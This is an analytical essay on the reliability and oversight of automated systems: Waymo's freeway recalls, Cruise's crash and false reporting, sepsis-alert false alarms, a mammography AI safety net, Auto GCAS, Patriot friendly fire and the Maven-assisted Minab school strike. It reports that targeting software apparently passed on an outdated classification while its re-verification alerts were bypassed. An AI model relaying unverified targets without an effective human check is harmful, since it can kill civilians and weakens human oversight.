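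The flood case began when an unoccupied Waymo car detected deep water on a 40 mph road and drove on slowly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. Waymo had no permanent fix when it filed the recall in May. These measures didn't prevent every repeat. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo paused its whole Atlanta service after cars met floodwater there and one needed to be recovered.

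### The freeway ban

Waymo has lost more service because of closed freeway lanes than for any other reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents in April and May 2026. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where people were working. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had prioritised avoiding other hazards.

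Waymo restricted freeway driving, then updated the software to recognise these zones better and slow down when the car might be in one. Cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, and public rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. But the failure recurred, with eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A day later, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

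On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Its cars kept running on city streets, so passengers lost only the faster routes. No published figure shows how many rides the company lost.

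Nobody was hurt in any of these incidents, and by some measures they were rare. Fox Business quotes Waymo as saying that its cars pass through more than 10,000 construction zones a day. At that pace, the 11 autumn incidents amount to about one for every 36,000 zones the cars passed through. The rate on freeways must have been much higher, because most of those zones were probably on city streets.

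The lack of injuries is also weaker evidence than it seems. After 24 incidents without a collision, the chance of a collision could still be as high as 12% per incident. The autumn incidents occurred at a rate of about 100 a year, so this upper limit would mean about a dozen collisions a year, some at speed and among pedestrians. The regulator's decision looks reasonable given that the alternative for passengers is a slower ride.

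This case supports the complement hypothesis more directly than Waymo's growth does. The company had the cars, the customers and permission to use freeways, but it lost its freeway business because one failure mode kept recurring. Its excellent record on city streets, where operating conditions are different, didn't prevent this.

### How Cruise lost its whole service

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, lost much more after one crash. In August 2023 California had allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

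The failure mode was an inappropriate safety response: the car pulled over after the crash. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking traffic after a minor collision, but Cruise's software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and did not detect the person under the car. In November, the company recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

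By then, Cruise's reporting of the crash had become as damaging as the crash. In early meetings with officials, its staff played a video but didn't mention that the car had dragged the woman, and connection problems kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that its cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

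Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and never reopened its driverless taxi service to the public. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand. The crash probably made both problems worse, but Cruise was also losing billions of dollars.

The software fix took about five weeks, so repair time can't explain why Cruise stayed closed for so long. Regulators who doubt a company's reports can't easily tell whether its repairs have worked. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* quotes a Waymo spokesperson as saying that the company had notified regulators proactively about its freeway problem in the spring. That may have helped Waymo keep the rest of its service, but its failures had also hurt nobody. Nobody can say how much each factor mattered from only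 two companies that differed in both harm and reporting.

### What test drivers' takeovers can show

Before driverless cars carried passengers, the main public measure of their reliability was disengagements, which occur when a test car leaves autonomous mode, often because the safety driver takes over. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They fitted the reliability growth model used for the refund shop, measuring exposure in miles. The table's mileages are calculated from their published rates, and its ranges are 95% confidence intervals based on their standard errors.

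| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove much further than the other companies. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements as Waymo but seven times the rate, so ranking the companies by raw counts would be misleading.

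The trend also depends on how irregular the monthly counts are. The standard model for counts, the Poisson distribution, assumes that events happen independently, which makes the variance of a monthly count equal to its average. Real counts often vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion. Pan and colleagues measured it with

φ = (sum over months of (y − μ)² / μ) / degrees of freedom

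where y is the number of disengagements in a month and μ is the number the model predicts. If the Poisson assumption holds, φ should be close to 1. For Waymo it was 2.03, so the counts had about twice the variance they should have had, and 224 disengagements carried roughly as much information as 110 independent ones.

Clustering is one likely cause. Cars in a fleet run the same software and meet the same conditions, so one weakness can produce several failures together, as it did when seven Waymos drove between the same cones in May 2026. New routes or a change in the mix of cars could have the same effect.

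Pan and colleagues corrected for overdispersion by multiplying the standard error of each trend by the square root of φ. Waymo's estimated trend, β, was −0.021, and the correction raised its standard error from 0.011 to 0.016. The apparent improvement had been close to statistically significant, but after the correction it could easily be explained by chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that the right response was to keep monitoring rather than report progress. The trends for Cruise and Pony AI remained significant after the correction.

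Waymo may still have improved. If its rate really fell by 2% a month, the total fall over the two years was about 40%, a large gain, but the data are compatible with anything from a 72% fall to a 28% rise. Waymo also started from a low rate, and a company may send its cars onto harder routes as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Disengagements are a poor measure of safety. They depend on when a safety driver chooses to take over, and they miss dangerous behaviour that the driver doesn't notice. A company could lower its rate by testing on easier roads or telling its drivers to intervene less. California still collects these reports from companies with testing permits, whose cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). But a robotaxi with no safety driver has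 no such takeovers to report. The nearest equivalents are requests for remote help and stalled cars. Outsiders could calculate how often a service fails without a crash only if its operator published both, along with its miles.

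## Operating records of warning systems in hospitals and fighter aircraft

Crash records contain little evidence of how much a robotaxi's needless caution inconveniences its passengers. Hospitals keep better records of false alarms, because they log each alert and can check later whether the patient was ill. Much of the evidence concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. Early antibiotics save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise at first, so many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when the risk looks high.

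### Why most alarms about a rare danger are false

Suppose 33 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a good detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 5% of the others. It will raise 30 true alarms and 48 false ones, so a nurse who answers an alarm will usually find a patient without sepsis. In general,

true alarms per false alarm = (d / (1 − d)) × (s / f)

where d is the share of patients in danger, s is the share of those patients that the detector catches, and f is the share of safe patients that it flags. Here there are 29 safe patients for each one in danger, so s has to be 29 times f before even half of the alarms are true.

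The figure of 33 sepsis cases per 1,000 stays comes from Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used detector, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, without showing its alerts to staff. It detected 62% of sepsis cases and flagged 12.4% of other patients, which makes about 20 true alarms and 120 false ones per 1,000 stays.

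Those figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues checked every hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for each true one. The ratio a nurse sees is probably between the two, depending on how often the system repeats an alert about the same patient.

Staff who keep answering false alarms eventually stop answering, which is known as alert fatigue. Penda Health relaxed its red alerts partly to avoid this. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic sepsis alerts in 2023. If the acknowledged alerts were a random sample, a detector that flagged 62% of septic patients would have brought only 8% of them to anyone's attention.

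Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours to reduce their number, but this can also hide a true one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the model became worse at distinguishing patients who were about to develop sepsis from the rest. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This is probably because patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alarm earlier, and the muting then hid the true alert.

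### Epic's sepsis model, before and after its redesign

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to more than half of US hospitals, and hundreds of them adopted the first version of its sepsis model. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays. The model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those who developed sepsis.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that a flagged patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis. Staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. If they had responded to every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s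 Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Doctors were already treating most of the septic patients the model flagged. Of those 843 patients, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 patients flagged, including those without sepsis.

The way Epic built the model helps explain this. Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, even though doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection. According to the commentary, the model's reported success rate was 87% overall, but only 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

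Epic disputed the Michigan study, saying the researchers had set a low threshold for alerts, which would produce more false alarms. It also cited a South Carolina study that linked the model to a 4% fall in sepsis deaths. The threshold argument is a weak defence, because the model missed two-thirds of cases at the threshold the researchers used and would have missed more at a higher one.

In 2022, Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model, which replaced the old formula with a more flexible kind of model and let each health system retrain it on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They set each version's threshold so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases. Depending on the health system,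 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the old version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% of those flagged by the new one.

The comparison is clean for operating records because both versions scored the same patients. At the same rate of missed cases, the redesign roughly halved the number of patients staff had to check. The complement hypothesis predicts this kind of repair, which cuts false alarms without missing more cases. But Wong and colleagues did not study whether patients did better, so the result does not yet show that the better detector made the hospital more useful.

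The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the new version can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all septic patients at the University of Michigan, so the model gave advance warning for only about 42% of the total.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The first version's performance also depended on the hospital, and was worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A reliability claim for such a model has to name the hospital as part of the model's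 operating envelope. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations, some of which may run several hospitals, were still using the old one.

### Sepsis alerts and deaths

Fewer deaths have been reported with two other systems. Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) with nurses and intensive care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how TREWS was changed after comments from clinicians so that it waited for a sign of organ failure before alerting anyone. Over two years at five hospitals, it raised 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 patient visits, and clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts.

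COMPOSER, the University of California San Diego's system, alerts emergency department nurses instead of doctors because nurses open patients' records more often. The table compares both systems with Epic's model.

| System | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Michigan study | 33% | 12% |
| Epic version 1, four health systems | 60% (fixed) | 7–14% |
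| Epic version 2, four health systems | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% |
| COMPOSER | 80% (fixed) | 20% |
| TREWS | 82% | 38% |

Only the two rows for the four health systems are directly comparable. The TREWS figure of 38% is the share of evaluated alerts that clinicians confirmed as sepsis, while the other figures are based on criteria that researchers applied to the records. Still, TREWS probably raises fewer false alarms. Sepsis is more common among patients who already show signs of organ failure, so waiting for those signs increases d in the formula but delays the warning.

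The evidence on deaths is less certain. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the TREWS outcome study, which followed 6,877 septic patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

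Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so the study is about how quickly staff responded and doesn't show what would have happened without TREWS. A clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the case is clear or the ward is quiet, and either could also improve the patient's chances. Taj and colleagues rated the study at serious risk of bias for this reason.

COMPOSER's developers studied 6,217 septic patients at two emergency departments, over the 705 days before they switched it on and the 145 days after (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). The death rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. The developers report a larger benefit of 1.9 percentage points because a statistical model predicted that the death rate would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER.

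More than half of the reported benefit therefore comes from a predicted rise that never happened. The prediction is reasonable, since the launch was in December and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Staff had spent six months preparing for the launch, which may have made them more alert to sepsis regardless of the software. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two sites.

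Another reason to doubt the estimated effect is that it seems too large for the change in treatment. The share of patients who received the full recommended treatment rose by 5 percentage points, or about 58 patients, and Boussina and colleagues estimate that 22 more patients survived. If better compliance were the only cause, it would have saved more than one in three of those 58. Faster treatment may have helped other patients too.

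COMPOSER might be worth using even if its true benefit is much smaller than reported. It raised about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses left only 5.9% of them unacknowledged. That is about 53 alerts for each reported life saved. If each alert took ten minutes to handle, staff would spend about nine hours per life saved, or 90 hours if the real benefit were a tenth as large. The study did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as from unnecessary antibiotics, so this estimate leaves it out.

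Taj and colleagues report stronger evidence from a health network that introduced a warning system at 19 hospitals in turn. The system was designed to detect any serious deterioration in a patient. Specially trained nurses reviewed its scores remotely and called the ward only when they were concerned. Patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days at hospitals that had the system than at those still waiting for it. Because the study compared the hospitals over the same period, a mild winter or a new treatment is less likely to explain the difference, although the hospitals that got the system first may have been better run.

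The review also covers two randomised trials of sepsis alerts. One tested an Epic alert that also notified a pharmacist, in 598 patients at a single US emergency department. Patients with the alert received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (24.1 compared with 22.5). So the model that performed so badly at Michigan also has some of the best evidence of benefit. The trial is small and needs repeating, but it suggests that a mediocre detector can still be useful if its alerts go to someone who will act on them.

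The other trial compared a better detector with a worse one, which few studies do. A Thai hospital used either a machine-learning alert or a rule-based one, depending on the shift. With the machine-learning alert, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60% with the rule-based alert. The median wait was only four minutes shorter, at 46 minutes instead of 50.

### When the model doesn't recognise the patient

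COMPOSER can also decline to make a prediction. It compares each patient's data with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients. If the data resemble neither group closely enough, perhaps because test results are missing or entered wrongly, it labels the case "indeterminate" (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*).

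In tests on past records, the model abstained on about 20% of the time periods it assessed for patients without sepsis and 8% of the periods for patients with sepsis. It rarely abstained on every period for a patient with sepsis. At a second hospital, it raised 78% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network in the emergency department and 86% fewer in intensive care.

These reductions overstate the improvement, because the share of emergency department alarms that were correct barely changed, from 13.0% to 13.4%. If both figures count the same alarms, true alarms must have fallen by almost the same proportion as false ones. COMPOSER still flagged more than 90% of septic patients at least once, so most of the lost true alarms may have been unnecessary repeats. The two models also differed in other ways, so abstention may not explain the whole reduction.

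Abstention does little harm here because nurses and doctors are watching the patient anyway. The main danger is that they take an abstention as a sign that the patient is fine. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate case, and suggest that some could prompt a specific action, such as ordering the missing tests.

### A second look at mammograms

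An alarm can also appear only after a person has made a decision that conflicts with the software's assessment. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues tested such a "safety net" in PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 German breast-screening sites (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). Two radiologists read every scan, as usual. If a radiologist using the AI software judged a scan clear but the software had rated it highly suspicious, the software marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The software also labelled more than half of all scans "normal" in the radiologists' work list.

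| Safety net, among 260,739 women screened with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 2,233 |
| Alerts the radiologist accepted | 1,077 |
| Women called back for tests as a result | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

The software raised an alert only after a radiologist had cleared the scan, so it never interrupted a radiologist who had already spotted the problem. Radiologists saw an alert on fewer than one scan in 100, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women called back because of an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women called back in the study.

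After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. In the raw data, however, they called back more women with AI, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4, and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 compared with 6.0.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" labels before choosing. Some read the scans labeled normal with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the likely cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the radiologists involved and the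 software's label.

Weighting or matching of this kind works only if researchers have recorded whatever influenced the choice. PRAIM's researchers had a record of the labels and had learned from radiologists how they used them. The TREWS researchers had no comparable record of why a clinician confirmed one alert sooner than another. PRAIM's adjustment is therefore more convincing, although it could have missed other influences and some of its researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

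The 204 cancers found through the safety net also provide a check on the adjusted result, because that count doesn't depend on the weighting. They amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, most of the estimated gain of 1.0. The count may still overstate the benefit, because the second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers, and a radiologist who knows the safety net is there may clear scans more readily.

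The "normal" labels may have made radiologists rely too much on the AI. Among scans with that label, radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group and 25 in the smaller comparison group. At the comparison group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The shortfall is consistent with over-reliance, but the numbers are small and the groups weren't randomised. Even if the labels caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net helped them find far more.

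More than half of the adjusted gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that sometimes never becomes dangerous. Eisemann and colleagues note that other studies also suggest AI may lead to more of these diagnoses. Follow-up is needed to determine how many of these women benefited from the diagnosis.

False alarms can also discourage people from returning for screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites US data in which 77% of women returned after a correct all-clear, but only 61% after a false alarm that led to extra follow-up. A safety net that found cancers by calling back many more healthy women could therefore lose some of its benefit at the next round. PRAIM's adjusted figures show no such increase in callbacks of healthy women.

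### The fighter jet that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014 and later to F-35s. Lockheed Martin, which developed it with NASA and the Air Force, says flying into the ground had caused about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. In many of these crashes the pilot had passed out in a hard turn or lost track of which way was up. Earlier systems only sounded a warning. Unconscious pilots couldn't hear it, and other pilots had learned to distrust it.

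The system continually calculates the path the jet would take if it started to recover now, by rolling upright and pulling up hard. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

Its designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The first means that the system must not cause an accident, so it does not intervene when its data are unreliable. The second means that it must not interfere with low flying and dive attacks. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last because pilots would switch off a system that endangered them or disrupted their attack runs.

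The engineers therefore defined a nuisance activation as a recovery that began while an alert pilot would still have been comfortable continuing. To find the limit of pilots' comfort, test pilots dived towards terrain and pulled up as late as they were willing to. They pulled up within a second or two of the last moment at which recovery was possible. Pilots also flew low-level routes and practice attacks with the system on to check that it did not activate.

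Waiting that long changes the odds, as waiting for organ failure does in TREWS. Ten seconds before impact, nearly every diving pilot is about to pull up, so an alarm would almost always be false. One second before the last chance to recover, nearly every pilot who hasn't pulled up is in trouble. An alarm is then more likely to be correct because d has risen, even if the detector is the same.

By 2023, the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. In 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona and the jet dived at more than 600 knots. The system pulled the jet out of the dive while the instructor was shouting at the student to recover.

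Each of these saves is better evidence than one extra survivor in a before-and-after study. Investigators can calculate where the jet was heading and check whether the pilot was responding, so they have a good idea of what would have happened without the system. Nobody can work that out for a single patient with sepsis. But the count leaves out nuisance activations and crashes the system failed to prevent, and it can't show whether pilots take more risks because they have the system.

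Auto GCAS uses fixed rules, a map of terrain that doesn't change, and the known physics of the aircraft. It doesn't learn, so its record is no evidence that a learned detector can be as accurate. Engineers have no comparable map of every harmful action for an AI agent that manages files or payments, and they can't use physics to calculate the last moment when stopping the agent would prevent harm.

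The order of priorities does transfer, as does the practice of testing false alarms with the people who will have to put up with them. The timing transfers to tasks where a late intervention still works. The refund shop could let its agent work uninterrupted and check only the payment, just before sending it. Late intervention is less suitable for sepsis, because antibiotics take hours to work and a doctor who waits for certainty may act too late.

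## Case reports from the military and from AI companies

Auto GCAS can safely take over from a pilot without permission because it only climbs away from the ground. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can also act without permission, but it fires missiles, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. Investigators of such events can often work out how the failure happened, whether anyone had foreseen it and what the owners did next. Their accounts cover only a few events, chosen because something went wrong.

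### The Patriot batteries of 2003

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station. Its software classifies each object the radar detects, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In automatic mode, the battery fires at missiles that threaten it unless an operator intervenes.

During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In a third incident, the pilot of a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was Iraqi.

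The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, blamed three weaknesses. The first was the identification system, in which a battery sends an aircraft a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft replies. The system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The second was poor communication between batteries and other air-defence systems. The third was that the batteries operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

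The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot engagements (two of 11) and called this unacceptable. Yet the two shootdowns occurred over 41,000 sorties, a rate of about one in 20,000. The share of false alarms was high because real threats were so rare, as with sepsis alerts. For friendly fire to make up 1% of engagements, the batteries could have shot down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 sorties.

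A British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, because it covered weapons from around the world instead of just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew served as a human check on the software, but they had about a minute to decide and probably lacked some of the skills they needed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that operators had spent 12 years training mainly on ballistic missiles, and that their ability to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

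Commanders first restricted the batteries between the two shootdowns. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that they had crews keep their launchers on standby so that the software could not fire on its own. On 2 April a crew saw what looked like a ballistic missile and brought the launchers to ready in case they needed them. The battery was still in automatic mode, and it fired. The standby order had not corrected the faulty classification, so it stopped protecting aircraft as soon as a crew brought its launchers to ready.

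These limits don't seem to have let any missiles through. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Few missiles arrived after the limits took effect, so this is weak evidence. But the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, so holding fire on anything that might be an aircraft interfered little with their job.

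In a bigger attack, with 30 missiles arriving within a minute, an operator who had to approve each shot would have only two seconds for each. The board still recommended giving operators more control, providing new displays, software and training, and repairing the identification system. In December 2004 the U.S. Army told Congress that it had already changed hardware, software and tactics. The Patriot stayed in service, unlike Cruise's robotaxis. It had stopped the missiles it was sent to stop, and the Army had nothing to replace it with.

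### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, helps US forces choose and plan strikes. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one screen, and Anthropic's Claude summarises documents for it. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system also identifies the unit best placed to attack each target and suggests which munitions to use.

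The system is fast. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) cites a US official who said that a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the 2,000 people who did the targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

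On the first day, a US missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

**Reported causes.** The public account of what went wrong comes mostly from unnamed officials. According to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, two people briefed on the preliminary findings said that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. In July, 25 US senators cited press reports that an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst had entered the note in a tool not connected to the main targeting database. Others later reviewed the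 site several times without updating the database.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's report that the targeting software also had its own alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Many outlets have repeated this, but it comes from the same few people who spoke to CNN.

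Accounts differ on how far AI was responsible. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials who blame the analysts who built the target list over many years. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes reports that Maven adopted the wrong classification and passed it on unverified. Both accounts can be true. People may have created the bad record, and software may have delivered it to a commander too quickly for anyone to question it.

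**Company statements.** Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in saying so. Asked about responsibility for targeting, the head of its UK business replied "That's not our role", according to Dataconomy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

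An officer from outside Central Command led the official inquiry and submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon had still not published it by 26 November. Outlook India describes the findings as outdated intelligence, stale satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting, but nobody outside the government can check that summary. The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress the inquiry was "complex" because the school stood on an active missile site. An official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further study.

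If the reports are right, the system presented an out-of-date record as a valid target. This is the same failure mode as the maintenance assistant's retrieval of a superseded procedure, with far worse consequences. An analyst had already noticed the change, and the software had flagged the data as old. An engineer scoring this failure in an FMEA might have given it a favorable detection score because it was detected at least twice, even though neither the analyst's note nor the software's alert could block the target.

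Speed is a poor excuse for skipping the check here. The school was a fixed building on a list that analysts had compiled long before the war, and the senators say the administration spent weeks planning. If checking a target against recent images takes an hour, 25 people could check 1,000 targets in one working week. Albergotti notes that even a search of Iranian business listings would have turned up the school.

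Speed matters more when the situation is changing. According to The Washington Institute, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Those figures are a commander's estimate, not a measurement. Still, a fast, imperfect warning is easy to defend when a crew that turns away because of a false missile warning loses only a little fuel.

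Critics of Maven often cite a different weakness, its accuracy at recognising objects in images. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures are old, and even a perfect image classifier would not have helped at Minab if nobody had used it to check the site again.

The Pentagon's use of Maven grew after the strike. *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core U.S. military system, memo says* reports that on 9 March the deputy defence secretary wrote to military leaders that Maven would become a programme of record, which secures its long-term use. Waymo lost its freeway service after two dozen incidents that hurt nobody, while Maven was linked to more than 150 deaths and has faced no publicly known new limits. This is probably because an unreliable system loses service only if someone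 with power over it objects to the failures. California could take away Waymo's permission, but the Pentagon decides for itself whether to keep using Maven, and the people who died were not its customers.

More strikes may not have made the targeting system more useful either, even though it would have scored well throughout the war if measured by strikes per day. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war went on. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

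Some remedies would cause little delay. The Decoder reports that targeting experts want software to compare each target with public maps and send anomalies to a person. This check would help only if a mismatch blocked the strike until somebody resolved it, because the existing alerts evidently didn't block strikes. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir now emphasises civilian protection in its marketing.

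### Two positions in US defence policy

US government documents disagree about whether more reliability work would help the country's forces use AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports the complement hypothesis. The plan, as quoted in Breaking Defense, says that developers often can't explain why a language model produced a given output, and that this "lack of predictability" makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It calls for research on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, so that the armed forces can use AI more. A 2023 Pentagon directive required realistic testing of autonomous weapons before fielding. It would not have covered much of what Maven does, because Maven recommends targets and people approve them.

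Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 holds that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. It lists testing and certification among the obstacles to fielding AI quickly, creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and aims to give the military new commercial models within 30 days of release. In May 2025, Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's operational testing office, which reports on whether weapons meet their reliability thresholds, by about half.

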